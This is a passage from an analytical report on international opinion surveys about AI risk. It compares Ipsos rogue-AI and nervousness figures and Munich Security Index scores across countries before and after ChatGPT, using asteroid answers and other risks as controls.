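The average for the comparison question, about an asteroid hitting the Earth, stayed at 22%. In the 31 countries with both figures, it rose by 0.2 points, while the average for the rogue-AI question rose by 7 points.

Subtracting the asteroid change leaves a rise of 8.8 points in the Anglophone countries, 5.3 in the English-official ones and 6.7 in the others, so a general readiness to call any disaster likely can't explain the average rise in 2023. The gap between the Anglophone and other countries falls to 2.1 points, with a standard error of 2.4.

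Changes in the asteroid answers explain more about individual countries. In China, the asteroid figure rose by 6 points, and subtracting that halves the 12-point rise in concern about AI. In Malaysia, it rose by 7 points, more than the rogue-AI figure did. In Germany, the asteroid figure fell by 6 points while the rogue-AI figure fell by only 1, so Germans may have become more worried about AI in a sample that was generally less inclined to expect disasters.

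Across the 31 countries, the changes on the two questions have a correlation of 0.58. Some of the variation between countries probably comes from who was sampled, or from national moods that affect every answer about disasters. Canada's 16-point rise may partly reflect these effects, since it came with a 5-point rise for asteroids and a 10-point rise in the share expecting a natural disaster to hit a major Canadian city.

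Natural disasters and extreme weather are a harder test, because expectations of both also rose. The average share of people expecting a natural disaster in a major city of their country rose from 45% to 51%, and the share expecting more extreme weather rose from 65% to 71%. In the same 31 countries, the two rises were about 4 points each, more than half the size of the rise for AI. These questions are poor controls, though, because people were reacting to recent events. An earthquake killed more than 50,000 people in Turkey and Syria in February 2023, and that year became the hottest then on record.

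People became more optimistic about some things. According to Ipsos, the share expecting a better year ahead rose from 65% to 70%, and the share saying the past year had been bad for their country fell from 73% to 70%. Fewer people expected inflation to rise. General pessimism therefore does not easily explain why people became gloomier about AI and the weather but not about their own prospects.

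### Was concern already rising?

The average was 27% in both 2021 and 2022, before ChatGPT, partly because the set of countries surveyed changed. Indonesia and Thailand, both above 40%, have no 2021 figure, and including them in 2022 helped to offset a fall elsewhere. The table below gives averages for the countries present in all four waves.

| Group and question | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
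| Four Anglophone countries, rogue AI | 21.5 | 23.0 | 32.5 | 29.8 |
| Four Anglophone countries, asteroid | 15.8 | 16.8 | 17.5 | 15.3 |
| 22 other countries, rogue AI | 27.6 | 25.0 | 32.4 | 33.0 |
| 22 other countries, asteroid | 15.6 | 18.7 | 19.2 | 18.4 |

Outside the Anglophone and English-official countries, concern about rogue AI was falling before 2023, so the later rise doesn't continue an existing trend. But the rise looks bigger when measured from that low point than from the first wave. Across the three waves, Spain went from 31% to 22% to 32%, Turkey from 43% to 34% to 43%, and Romania from 24% to 15% to 26%. Concern in each country rose by about 10 points between the last two waves but ended no more than 2 points above its level in the first.

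France, the Netherlands and Brazil provide better evidence of a rise. Their rogue-AI figures barely moved between 2021 and 2022, rose by 10 or 11 points in 2023, and stayed there in 2024. In France and the Netherlands, the asteroid figure was no higher in 2023 than in 2021.

Measured from 2021 instead of 2022, the rise in the 22 countries is 4.8 points, and 18 of them were higher in 2023. The Anglophone countries rose by 11.0 points over the same two years. Of that 6.2-point gap, 4.2 points had opened by early November 2022, before ChatGPT and before either statement, so the warnings can't have caused that part. The full gap is at least twice its standard error, but it is weaker evidence for an effect of English-language warnings than its size suggests.

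Asteroid answers make the 2021 baseline even more awkward, because in the 22 countries they rose by 3.6 points between 2021 and 2023, only 1.1 points less than concern about AI. Nearly all of the asteroid rise came in 2022. NASA deliberately crashed a spacecraft into an asteroid on 26 September 2022, less than a month before the interviews, and the news may have made an impact seem more plausible. If the news were the whole explanation, asteroid answers should have fallen back in 2023, but they didn't.

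Neither 2021 nor 2022 is clearly the better baseline, so it seems best to compare both with both of the later years. 2022 comes immediately before the events in question, but several countries then returned so closely to their 2021 levels that it suggests some of the 2022 samples were unusual.

### After 2023

Ipsos' *Predictions 2025 Report* (2024) found the average unchanged at 35%. Ipsos called this surprising because a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike had crashed computers around the world that July. A rogue AI did not cause the outage, but Ipsos evidently expected people to connect the two.

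The average held steady, but countries moved in opposite directions. Concern fell by 6 points in Canada and 4 in Britain, and hardly changed in the United States and Australia. It rose by 6 points in Italy, Malaysia and Turkey and by 7 in Peru. Ireland, which had no 2023 figure, stood at 31%. Compared with 2022, concern was now up by 6.8 points in the four Anglophone countries and by 7.7 in the 24 others, so the small extra Anglophone rise of 2023 had disappeared within a year.

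The largest change was in China, where the share expecting a rogue AI fell from 48% to 32% between 2023 and 2024. The asteroid figure fell further, from 36% to 17%, and the share expecting a new pandemic dropped by 12 points. Chinese respondents had become less likely to predict several kinds of disaster, so the fall in the AI figure is weak evidence about their view of AI in particular. The gap between the rogue-AI and asteroid figures grew from 6 points in 2022 to 12 in 2023 and 15 in 2024, so by that measure concern specific to AI rose in both years.

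Averaging 2021 with 2022, and 2023 with 2024, reduces the influence of any one unusual survey wave. Between the two periods, concern rose in 21 of the 22 other countries and stayed level in Poland. The average rise was 6.4 points, or 4.7 after subtracting asteroid answers. This is probably the fairest single estimate of the change outside the Anglophone countries, and it is much larger than noise would explain.

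In the Anglophone countries, belief rose by 8.9 points on the same basis, or 8.8 after subtracting asteroid answers. The simple gap between their rise and the rise elsewhere is 2.5 points, with a standard error of 2.1. Subtracting asteroid answers widens the gap to 4.0 points, with a standard error of 1.1 to 1.6, depending on the method used to estimate the spread among only four countries. The wider gap passes the usual threshold for statistical significance, but that result depends on asteroid answers being a fair control during 2022, when they were unusual. An extra Anglophone rise of a few points is plausible, but the evidence for it is much weaker than the evidence for the rise elsewhere.

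The series then stops, as Ipsos' *Predictions 2026 Report* (2025) includes neither the rogue-AI nor the asteroid question. Its only questions about AI are whether it will destroy or create jobs. The published data would therefore not show any later rise or fall in belief that AI might escape control.

### Who answered, and what "likely" means

Ipsos' samples in countries such as Brazil and Indonesia are more urban and educated than the general population. If the rise occurred only among such people, it should be larger there than in countries whose samples represent all adults under 75.

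The rise in concern was not confined to the urban elites of middle-income countries. Between 2022 and 2023, concern rose by 7.0 points in the twelve countries in the "other" group whose samples Ipsos considered representative in its 2025 methodology, including France, Japan, Poland and South Korea. It rose by 6.5 points in the eleven countries with more urban, educated or affluent samples, a group that includes China on the basis of Ipsos' 2023 description. (Switzerland was not in the 2025 survey.) An online panel can still miss people who rarely use the internet, even when Ipsos weights it to match the census.

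The levels are less reliable than the changes. In 2024, 53% of Indian respondents thought a rogue AI was likely to cause havoc the following year, but 53% also thought aliens were likely to visit the Earth, and 51% thought an asteroid was likely to hit it. Many of these people were probably agreeing with whatever they heard, or answering a question about what might conceivably happen. Malaysians distinguished more between the scenarios, with 64% thinking havoc from a rogue AI was likely and 27% thinking a visit from aliens was. Even so, this doesn't show that most Malaysians are planning for a disaster within a year.

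The answers seem to express how threatening AI feels rather than a forecast for the coming year. In autumn 2023, 35% of people on average expected an AI that nobody could shut down to cause significant havoc during 2024. No such disaster occurred, yet the same share expected one in 2025. People who had made a considered prediction might have lowered it after an uneventful year.

Respondents could also take "significant havoc" to mean anything from a trading program that wipes out savings before engineers can stop it to the end of human control. Because the question covers only the next year, it could miss much of the long-term fear that the warnings were most likely to create, while picking up a vaguer fear about the near future that ChatGPT could have produced by itself.

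## How serious a national risk people judge AI to be

Respondents to the Munich Security Index rate how serious a risk "autonomous robots/artificial intelligence" poses to their own country, which is broader than the single scenario in the rogue-AI question. Between autumn 2022 and autumn 2023, the average AI risk score across eleven countries rose from 43 to 50. The score rose in nine of the eleven, including five of the six where English has no official role. It rose noticeably more in Britain, Canada and the United States than elsewhere, a difference for which the rogue-AI answers gave only weak evidence.

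### How five answers make one score

Each respondent rates from 0 to 10 how great a risk AI poses to the country, how bad the damage would be and how prepared the country is. Respondents also say whether the risk will grow or shrink over the next year. For timing, they choose one of eight answers, from 1 ("now or in the next few months") to 8 (never). Kekst CNC converts the timing answers to a scale from 0 to 10 and reverses them, along with the preparedness ratings, so that a higher number always means more worry. It then adds the five averages and doubles the sum:

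AI risk score = 2 × (overall risk + trajectory + severity + imminence + lack of preparedness)

The published country pages don't give the five averages, so the following figures are invented to reproduce Britain's score of 53 in autumn 2023. Suppose Britons rated the overall risk at 5.2, the trajectory at 6.0 (where 5 means no change) and the damage at 5.4. Suppose their average answer on timing was 4.5, halfway between "in the next 10 years" and "in the next 20 years". On the new scale that becomes 10 × (8 − 4.5)/7, or 5.0. If they rated preparedness at 5.1, the reversed figure is 4.9. The score is then

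2 × (5.2 + 6.0 + 5.4 + 5.0 + 4.9) = 53.

Britain's score had been 38 a year earlier. A 15-point rise means the average Briton moved about one and a half steps toward worry on each of the five scales.

The score is a poor measure of how much people fear extinction. Someone who expects AI to destroy humanity in 40 years might rate the overall risk at 9, the damage at 10 and preparedness at 2, but expect no change next year and choose "later than 30 years" for timing, which gives a score of 67. A translator who thinks AI is already wrecking his profession would score 80 if he rated the overall risk at 8, the trajectory at 8, the damage at 7 and preparedness at 3, and chose "now" for timing. The category also includes robots, so the score can reflect worries about factory jobs or military drones.

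The country pages report the share of people who expect a risk to become serious within five years. In Canada, that share for AI rose from 45% in autumn 2022 to 50% in November 2025, while the score rose by 12 points. In France, the share rose from 44% to 53% and the score by 13 points. People seem to have changed their views more on how bad AI would be, or how ready their country was, than on how soon it would become a problem. The 2024 edition is less useful for comparing these shares. *Munich Security Report 2024* (Bunde, Eisentraut and Schütte, 2024) corrected shares that were displayed wrongly on its country pages, though the scores were unaffected.

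### The scores since 2021

Wyld tabulates the scores from four editions. He labels them by publication year, so his "2024" figures come from interviews in autumn 2023. The table below uses the interview dates and adds the first wave, from the Munich Security Conference's *Munich Security Index 2021* (2021), and the latest, from Kekst CNC.

| Country | Feb–Mar 2021 | Nov 2021 | Oct–Nov 2022 | Oct–Nov 2023 | Nov 2024 | Nov 2025 | Change 2022–23 |
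|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Anglophone** | | | | | | | |
| United Kingdom | 34 | 35 | 38 | 53 | 54 | 56 | +15 |
| Canada | 39 | 39 | 42 | 55 | 55 | 54 | +13 |
| United States | 38 | 41 | 41 | 52 | 52 | 58 | +11 |
| *Average* | 37.0 | 38.3 | 40.3 | 53.3 | 53.7 | 56.0 | +13.0 |
| **English-official** | | | | | | | |
| South Africa | 43 | 49 | 47 | 55 | 53 | 52 | +8 |
| India | 48 | 55 | 43 | 42 | 43 | 45 | −1 |
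| *Average* | 45.5 | 52.0 | 45.0 | 48.5 | 48.0 | 48.5 | +3.5 |
| **Other** | | | | | | | |
| Brazil | 48 | 49 | 46 | 57 | 55 | 54 | +11 |
| Germany | 38 | 44 | 45 | 55 | 59 | 53 | +10 |
| Italy | 35 | 39 | 40 | 49 | 52 | 51 | +9 |
| France | 40 | 40 | 42 | 49 | 52 | 55 | +7 |
| Japan | 47 | 48 | 48 | 51 | 53 | 53 | +3 |
| China | 31 | 27 | 39 | 34 | 34 | 23 | −5 |
| *Average* | 39.8 | 41.2 | 43.3 | 49.2 | 50.8 | 48.2 | +5.8 |
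| *Average without China* | 41.6 | 44.0 | 44.2 | 52.2 | 54.2 | 53.2 | +8.0 |

Wyld's autumn 2023 figures match the Munich Security Conference's chart for all eleven countries, but his text is less reliable than his tables. He writes that the British score went from 41 to 52, but those are the American figures, and his table gives 35 and 54 for Britain. He also says that scores in Brazil, China, India and South Africa rose by 8.16% overall, but that is the rise for South Africa alone, and his averages for the four countries give a rise of less than 3%.

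The G7 average rose unevenly, although Wyld also describes scores there as "steadily rising". It went from 41 in November 2021 to 42 in autumn 2022, then to 52 a year later and 54 in November 2024. About three-quarters of the rise came in the year that included the releases of ChatGPT and GPT-4 and both statements.

The year before, between November 2021 and autumn 2022, AI's score moved by no more than 3 points in the nine countries other than China and India. It rose by 3 in Canada and Britain and fell by 3 in Brazil. It rose by 12 in China and fell by 12 in India, but according to the Munich Security Conference's 2023 edition, China's scores for most risks rose by 10 to 20 points that year and most of India's fell by about 10. Wyld's suggestion that Indians had become familiar with AI is therefore not needed to explain the fall in India.

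The rise in 2023 was different because it went against the general trend. Across all the countries surveyed, the Munich Security Conference recorded falls for 21 risks and increases for only ten. AI had the second-largest increase, after radical Islamic terrorism, and the survey took place within weeks of the Hamas attacks on Israel. General pessimism about the world can't explain why concern about AI rose while fears of food shortages, energy disruption and nuclear weapons fell.

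Sampling noise isn't a likely explanation either. The reports don't give the standard deviation of individual scores, but if it is about 20 points, which is a guess, the standard error of a change between two waves of 1,000 people is √(20²/1000 + 20²/1000), or 0.9 points. Sampling noise alone would then rarely produce a change above 2 points, and in 2023 every country's change except India's was larger than that.

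A change of method is harder to rule out. The Munich Security Conference describes quotas for gender, age and region in its autumn 2022 survey, and also lists education and income for autumn 2023. The later report may only describe the same procedure more fully. But if the quotas were new and brought in more people with little schooling or low incomes, they could have changed the scores, particularly in countries where online panels lean toward the educated middle class. They would not easily explain why the score for AI rose while the scores for most other risks fell.

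### A clearer gap between English speakers and others

Concern about AI as a national risk rose by an average of 13.0 points in the three Anglophone countries and 5.8 points in the six others, a difference-in-differences of 7.2 points (standard error 2.7). Excluding China reduces the gap to 5.0 points (standard error 1.8). With so few countries, a gap must be nearly two and a half times its standard error to be statistically significant, and both gaps narrowly meet that threshold.

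Counting combinations gives a similar result. The nine countries form 84 possible groups of three, and only two had an average rise of 13 points or more. They are the Anglophone group and the same group with Brazil in place of the United States. In the Ipsos data, about 15% of random groups matched the Anglophone rise.

The two groups had also followed similar trends beforehand, as the method requires. Between early 2021 and autumn 2022, the Anglophone average rose by 3.3 points and the average of the other countries, excluding China, rose by 2.6. The gap does not depend on one unusual wave, since it is 5.1 points when the average of the two waves before 2023 is compared with the average of the next two.

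Low starting scores explain only part of the gap. The Anglophone countries were less worried than most in 2022, and in 2021 the Munich Security Conference had listed AI among the things that concerned Canadians less. These countries may have had more room to catch up. But Canada and the United States started at 42 and 41, almost level with France and Italy at 42 and 40, and then rose by an average of 12 points, compared with 8 for France and Italy.

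This is better evidence for diffusion through English-language news than the rogue-AI answers are, and it appears where agenda-setting theory would predict, in people's ratings of national risks. But the three Anglophone countries share newspapers, television and social media. If their changes have a correlation of 0.5, Galton's objection reduces them to one and a half independent cases. Britain also hosted the AI Safety Summit during the fieldwork, which may have added to its 15 points. And people in all three countries could use ChatGPT in the language it handled best.

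South Africa and India don't fit the pattern. English-language newspapers are common in both, but concern rose by 8 points in South Africa, the same as the average for non-English-speaking countries excluding China, and didn't rise in India. In Brazil, where far fewer people read English, concern rose as much as in the United States.

### Why the two trackers disagree about China and Germany

Between autumn 2022 and autumn 2023, the share of Chinese people expecting a rogue AI rose by 12 points, while China's AI risk score fell by 5. In Germany, the rogue-AI share fell by 1 point and the risk score rose by 10. These two countries account for most of the disagreement between the trackers. The correlation between changes on the two measures is 0.28 across all eleven countries and 0.85 without China and Germany. Dropping the worst-fitting cases always improves a correlation, so the second figure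 overstates how well the trackers agree.

Timing isn't the reason, since Ipsos and Kekst CNC interviewed people in nearly the same weeks in both years.

The different wording of the two questions could explain the German results. A German worried about jobs, fake videos or surveillance might rate AI as a much greater national risk without believing that a program will soon escape control. For China, wording is a better explanation for the difference in levels than for the two measures moving in opposite directions. A Chinese respondent might think that a rogue AI will cause havoc somewhere and still trust her own government to cope. But that trust would have had to grow a good deal within one year for the national-risk score to fall while the rogue-AI figure rose.

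A more mundane explanation is that Chinese scores for different risks rise and fall together. In autumn 2023 almost every Chinese score fell, by about 9 points on average, according to the Munich Security Conference's chart of changes. The AI score fell by less than most, so AI became more prominent relative to other risks. Chinese answers in the Ipsos survey drifted the other way that year, with those on asteroids rising by 6 points. In Germany, scores for risks other than AI fell by about 3 points on average, and the Ipsos answers on asteroids fell by 6.

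Allowing for these drifts removes most of the conflict.

| | Rogue-AI answers, change 2022–23 | Same, minus asteroid change | AI risk score, change 2022–23 | Same, minus average change in other risks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | +12 | +6 | −5 | about +4 |
| Germany | −1 | +5 | +10 | about +13 |

After the adjustment, worry specific to AI rose in both countries on both measures. The last column is rough, especially for Germany, where the average includes fears of energy shortages and Russia that had eased for good reasons. Those falls don't mean Germans had become generally less inclined to call things risky, so the +13 probably overstates the rise.

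The trackers' results are also closer over a longer period, and they differ more on when worry rose than on whether it rose. From November 2021 to November 2024, China's AI risk score and the share of Chinese people expecting a rogue AI both rose by 7 points. In Germany, the score rose by 15 points and the share by 8.

China's score had reached 39 by early November 2022, before the release of ChatGPT and both warning statements, and then declined. The raw scores therefore don't suggest that the events of 2023 made Chinese people more worried. Wyld sees "growing concerns over privacy and control issues with AI", but he compares only the first and last of his figures, 27 and 34.

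Censorship may affect the Chinese answers too. The Munich Security Conference warns that people in autocracies may not feel free to say what they think, and advises particular caution about the Chinese results. Fear of speaking out should lower the Munich score more than the Ipsos figure, because rating the country as unprepared is a criticism of the government, unlike predicting a rogue AI. In November 2025, only 12% of Chinese respondents rated their country as unprepared for AI, compared with 23% in Japan and 33% in Brazil. But Indians gave similarly low figures for every risk on the list, and criticizing the government is less dangerous there.

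Constant caution among Chinese respondents would also keep the scores low, but it wouldn't make them rise and fall. For caution to explain the changes, respondents would have had to speak more freely in autumn 2022, when most scores rose steeply, and then become more guarded. That was the last autumn of the zero-Covid lockdowns, and real anxiety about the lockdowns might have affected every answer. But in that case Ipsos's Chinese figures should also have risen in 2022 and fallen in 2023, and its asteroid figure rose in 2023.

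The most likely cause is a change in the samples. Each company draws its Chinese respondents from online panels. If the mix of people changes between years, or if a new group is more inclined to pick high numbers, the answers to every question shift. The Munich survey may have added education and income quotas in 2023, which would have had that kind of effect. If so, neither the 12-point rise nor the 5-point fall is a reliable guide to Chinese opinion about AI.

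### After 2023

Outside China, scores mostly stayed high but did not jump again. In the year to November 2024, they rose most in Germany, by 4 points, and in France and Italy, by 3 each. They were unchanged in Canada and the United States and fell by 2 points in Brazil and South Africa. Scores had still risen more in English-speaking countries than elsewhere, but the difference was therefore a little smaller than before, as it had been on the rogue-AI question.

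The results were more mixed in November 2025. Germany's AI score fell from 59, the highest in any country until then, to 53. The American score rose from 52 to 58, the highest of the eleven countries. Kekst CNC's American country page appears to show 53, but the overview chart shows 58, which fits the 6-point increase in the chart of changes. Americans rated 23 of the risks on the list as more serious than a year before, so some of that increase was probably not specific to AI.

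China's score fell by 11 points to 23, about half of India's and less than half of every other country's. Chinese scores for other risks also fell, by about 9 points on average, so most of the drop was not specific to AI. National pride might explain the rest by making AI seem less dangerous, since the Chinese company DeepSeek had impressed the world with its AI models earlier that year.

The 2026 edition also describes a different scale for whether a risk will grow, with five answers from "increase a lot" to "decrease a lot" instead of the eleven points described in earlier reports. If Kekst CNC changed the question and not only the description, small differences between 2024 and 2025 may reflect the new scale rather than a change in opinion.

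AI is still not among people's top worries. In the combined G7 ranking, it rose from 29th of 31 risks in November 2021 to 21st of 32 in autumn 2023, then was 22nd of 33 a year later and 17th of 32 in November 2025. Over the same period, it moved from 23rd to 21st, then to 17th and 18th, in the combined ranking for Brazil, India, China and South Africa. AI's latest rise in the G7 ranking came mainly from lower scores for other risks, since its own average score rose by less than half a point that year. Canadians, for example, rated AI slightly lower than in 2024, but they also lowered their ratings of every other risk except trade wars and the United States.

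Rankings can also make AI's advance look more dramatic than it was. The Munich Security Conference's executive summary for 2024 lists AI in 15th place with "+15" beside it for both Britain and the United States, but AI's score rose by 15 points in Britain and 11 in the United States. In November 2025, people in the G7 worried most about cyberattacks, an economic or financial crisis, and disinformation campaigns by enemies. AI could make any of these worse, and people who fear it for that reason may give the high rating to cyberattacks or disinformation instead.

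## Nervousness about AI and belief in catastrophe

The claim that the world has become more afraid of AI rests largely on the Ipsos AI Monitor's question about whether AI products make people nervous. Ipsos' *AI is making the world more nervous* reported that 52% of respondents were nervous in 2023. *Public Opinion*, from Stanford University's AI research institute, HAI, cites the same figure, up 13 points, as evidence that people worldwide are more nervous.

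Ipsos has nervousness figures up to spring 2026, but its rogue-AI series stops in 2024, so it would be useful if nervousness could stand in for belief in catastrophe. On average, both measures jumped in 2023 and then stayed about level, but any two series that jump once in the same year will look alike. A better test is whether the same countries are high on both measures, and whether both rise in the same countries.

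### The jump in nervousness

Ipsos first asked about nervousness between 19 November and 3 December 2021, according to its *Opinions about AI vary depending on countries' level of economic development*. Ipsos' *Global Opinions and Expectations about Artificial Intelligence* (2022) reports that the online questionnaire described AI as computers and robots doing things that traditionally require human intelligence, then asked whether respondents agreed with eight statements. The statement about nervousness drew the least agreement, averaging 39% across 28 countries.

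The average was 52% in the wave of 26 May to 9 June 2023. Ipsos (2024) reports a rise of 12 points, with an increase in every country that had an earlier figure, though the list of countries had changed between waves. The simple average rose by 11 points in the 25 countries with published figures for both waves. The table uses the 2023 figures from Ipsos (2024), which Ipsos (2025) repeats.

| Country | Nov–Dec 2021 | May–June 2023 | Apr–May 2024 | Mar–Apr 2025 | Change 2021–23 |
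|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Anglophone** | | | | | |
| Australia | 51 | 69 | 64 | 67 | +18 |
| Great Britain | 50 | 65 | 64 | 61 | +15 |
| Canada | 49 | 63 | 63 | 64 | +14 |
| United States | 52 | 63 | 64 | 64 | +11 |
| Ireland | n/a | 62 | 67 | 64 | n/a |
| New Zealand | n/a | 63 | 66 | n/a | n/a |
| *Average of the first four* | 50.5 | 65.0 | 63.8 | 64.0 | +14.5 |
| **English-official** | | | | | |
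| India | 53 | 58 | 51 | 65 | +5 |
| South Africa | 52 | 53 | 54 | 47 | +1 |
| Singapore | n/a | 53 | 56 | 58 | n/a |
| **Other** | | | | | |
| Italy | 26 | 50 | 43 | 44 | +24 |
| France | 32 | 52 | 49 | 50 | +20 |
| Chile | 36 | 54 | 51 | 60 | +18 |
| Brazil | 35 | 51 | 47 | 46 | +16 |
| Sweden | 37 | 53 | 56 | 55 | +16 |
| Hungary | 31 | 46 | 44 | 55 | +15 |
| Netherlands | 36 | 50 | 49 | 52 | +14 |
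| Argentina | 33 | 46 | 47 | 46 | +13 |
| Peru | 35 | 47 | 50 | 47 | +12 |
| South Korea | 32 | 44 | 40 | 40 | +12 |
| Mexico | 38 | 48 | 48 | 54 | +10 |
| Germany | 37 | 46 | 44 | 46 | +9 |
| Belgium | 42 | 50 | 51 | 50 | +8 |
| Poland | 30 | 38 | 37 | 40 | +8 |
| Malaysia | 48 | 55 | 50 | 55 | +7 |
| Colombia | 39 | 45 | 48 | 56 | +6 |
| Turkey | 48 | 54 | 53 | 58 | +6 |
| Japan | 20 | 23 | 25 | 29 | +3 |
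| Spain | 48 | 51 | 48 | 51 | +3 |
| *Average of the 19 above* | 35.9 | 47.5 | 46.3 | 49.2 | +11.6 |
| China | 30 | n/a | 34 | n/a | n/a |
| Indonesia | n/a | 48 | 48 | 43 | n/a |
| Thailand | n/a | 57 | 52 | 58 | n/a |

Six of the 25 rises are 6 points or less and could be sampling noise. The other 19 are too large to be noise, and most are in countries where English is not an official language. So unease about AI products grew outside the English-speaking world.

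Nervousness rose by 2.9 points more in the Anglophone countries than in the 19 others, with a standard error of about 2. By spring 2025 that extra rise had shrunk to 0.3 points. But nervousness was already 14.6 points higher in the Anglophone countries in late 2021, before ChatGPT was released. Anyone who looks only at recent figures could easily mistake this older gap for an effect of the English-language warnings.

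The published averages for nervousness since 2023 are 50% in 2024 and 53% in 2025. In 2024 Ipsos suggested two explanations for why worry had stopped rising. It might have peaked as people grew used to AI, or it might have leveled off only until new tools pushed it higher. Little has happened since to favor either explanation. In the English-speaking countries, nervousness ranged from 62% to 69% in 2023 and from 62% to 67% in spring 2026.

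Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) nevertheless describes nervousness as growing, because the average rose by 2 points between 2024 and 2025. That rise only reversed the previous year's dip. The report also singles out India, where nervousness rose by 14 points after falling by 7 the year before. Swings that large probably reflect who answered the survey as much as what Indians think.

### Nervous countries and countries that expect a rogue AI

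In 2023 the six Anglophone countries were the six most nervous countries surveyed, but none of them was above the 35% average on the rogue-AI question that autumn. Malaysia and Indonesia were among the four countries where a majority expected a rogue AI, yet Malaysia was only slightly more nervous than average and Indonesia was less nervous.

If 63% of Canadians are nervous and 33% expect havoc from a rogue AI, at least 30% are nervous without expecting it. In Indonesia, more people expected a rogue AI than were nervous. In autumn 2024, 54% of Indonesians thought a rogue AI likely, but only 48% called themselves nervous in spring 2024 and 43% in spring 2025. At least 6% to 11% must therefore expect an AI that nobody can shut down without being nervous about AI products. These minimums are valid only if the different samples represent the same population.

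Across the 29 countries with 2023 figures for both, nervousness about AI and belief in a rogue AI have a correlation of only 0.31. Without the five Anglophone countries the correlation is 0.57, so nervousness is a rough guide to that belief among the other 24. It is least reliable for comparing English-speaking countries with the rest, which is the comparison that matters most here.

The World Economic Forum treated answers about rogue AI as a measure of nervousness when it described the 2022 results as "AI angst", highest in countries such as India, Indonesia and China. Indians were more nervous than average, but only 30% of respondents in China had called themselves nervous in late 2021, 9 points below the average.

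Whether concern rose depends on changes over time, and changes in nervousness are also only weakly related to changes in rogue-AI answers. Between late 2021 and 2023, the two correlated at 0.30 across 25 countries, below the roughly 0.40 needed for statistical significance. Italy had the largest rise in nervousness, 24 points, but belief in a rogue AI rose by only 4 points. In South Africa, nervousness rose by 1 point and belief in a rogue AI by 9. The correlation falls to 0.23 if the rogue-AI comparison starts in 2022 instead of 2021.

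Sampling noise weakens such correlations, so the true one is probably somewhat higher, but it would have to be much higher for researchers to estimate missing rogue-AI figures from nervousness. Between 2023 and 2024, nervousness fell by 5 to 7 points in Italy, Malaysia and Thailand, while belief in a rogue AI rose by 4 to 6. Across 28 countries, the changes in the two measures had a slightly negative correlation. Most of the changes were small enough to be noise, so this is weak evidence of a negative relationship, but it gives no reason to think that changes in belief can be inferred from the nervousness figures for 2025 and 2026.

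Nervousness is correlated a little more strongly with the Munich AI risk scores. Across the ten countries in both surveys, changes in the two measures between late 2021 and 2023 have a correlation of 0.49. This may be because both reflect worries about jobs, privacy and fake news, but ten countries are too few to be sure.

### What makes people nervous

Someone can be nervous about AI and still think it does more good than harm. As the share of people who were nervous rose from 39% to 52%, the share who thought AI products had more benefits than drawbacks also rose, from 52% to 54%, and it reached 56% in 2025. In Germany, the share who were nervous rose 9 points between 2021 and 2025, while the share who saw a net benefit rose 12 points. People would be unlikely to see more benefit in AI if they had come to expect catastrophe.

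The 2021 results are similar. Business owners were more nervous than the general public (48% against 39%), but they were also more likely to think the benefits outweighed the drawbacks (63% against 52%). Age made almost no difference. Perhaps people with more at stake in AI had more reason to be both nervous and positive.

In 2025, Ipsos looked into the causes of nervousness about AI. On average, 35% of respondents expected AI to worsen their country's job market and 31% expected it to improve it. People were most uncomfortable with AI that creates disinformation or political ads, writes news stories or screens job applicants, none of which requires an AI that has escaped human control.

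Ipsos also suggests that distrust of government explains some of the nervousness, but its survey results fit that explanation poorly. Only 31% of Americans trusted their government to regulate AI responsibly, the lowest share in the survey. Trust was almost as low in Japan, at 32%, but the Japanese were the least nervous public surveyed. Singaporeans were the most trusting, at 81%, and 58% of them were nervous. Distrust explains belief in a rogue AI even less well, because Indonesians and Malaysians had the second- and third-highest trust in their governments and were also among the most likely to expect a rogue AI.

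### One reading from autumn 2023

Ipsos's poll for the Halifax International Security Forum, a yearly meeting on defense, covered worries closer to catastrophe than the nervousness question did. It included the question about a defense system breaking free of human control. Ipsos interviewed 23,220 adults in 30 countries between 22 September and 6 October 2023. *Citizens of 30 Countries Assess Threats and Engagement in International Affairs* (Bricker, 2023) reports that 69% were very or somewhat worried about autonomous weapons such as drones and robots. More people were worried about AI used for surveillance (73%), hacking (74%) and deepfakes (75%).

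Respondents also chose among three predictions: AI will become a threat to world peace, help nations get along better, or have no effect on relations between them. On average, the most popular answer drew 41%. Far more people were worried about AI weapons than predicted that AI would threaten peace, but questions that ask whether something worries people easily produce high percentages.

India shows how much people's answers depend on the wording of the question. Indians were the least worried of the 30 publics about each of the four dangers, at 54% to 56%. A few weeks later, 52% of Indians told Ipsos that a rogue AI was likely to cause havoc within the year, one of the highest shares of any country surveyed. Ipsos interviewed most of its Indian respondents face to face in both surveys, so a change of interview method doesn't explain the difference. Indians were also the most confident, at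 70%, that their government could respond if an AI-based defense system escaped human control. Perhaps many expected trouble but also expected the government to handle it.

Bricker's report does include a more general question that Ipsos had asked before. On average, 59% agreed that the revolution in digital technology would destroy democratic freedoms, only 2 points more than the last time. This is modest evidence that the jump in nervousness was about AI rather than technology in general.

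### Two series with earlier baselines

The accounting firm KPMG has funded large surveys of trust in AI with Australian universities. For the first global survey, *Trust in artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2023), University of Queensland researchers asked people in 17 countries whether they were willing to trust AI, whether they accepted it, what emotions they felt about it and which risks concerned them. The Brazilian interviews took place before the country's October 2022 election, and so before ChatGPT's release.

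In that survey, 68% of the French said they were fearful of AI, more than in any other country. Less than a year earlier, 32% of the French had told Ipsos that AI products made them nervous, one of the lower figures. Opinion may have shifted somewhat, but a 36-point difference is hard to explain without the wording, since Ipsos asked about products that use AI and the other survey asked about AI itself. Australians gave nearly the same answer to both, with 49% fearful and 51% nervous. Comparing the French 68% with a later figure from a different survey would show a large but meaningless fall in fear.

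KPMG's later survey, with the University of Melbourne, reached 48,340 people in 47 countries, according to Stanford HAI. These included all 17 of the earlier countries, so answers can be compared over time wherever the researchers repeated a question. Stanford HAI reports only the later results, mostly on trust and use at work. It also warns that the online samples in some emerging economies were younger, more urban and more educated than the population. A comparison would still measure trust and general fear rather than belief in catastrophe, and it would cover a period that included ChatGPT, both warnings and two more years of new products. The risks that Gillespie and colleagues highlight are mainly cyberattacks, job losses, the loss of skills and harmful use.

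The World Risk Poll, which Gallup runs for the British safety charity Lloyd's Register Foundation, has far wider coverage. In 2019 Gallup asked 154,195 people in 142 countries whether AI would mostly help or mostly harm people in their country over the next 20 years. Gallup described AI as "machines or robots that can think and make decisions", according to The Next Web's *Study reveals big regional divides in views on AI risks*. The share expecting mostly harm was 49% in Latin America and the Caribbean, 47% in North America, 43% in Europe and 11% in East Asia.

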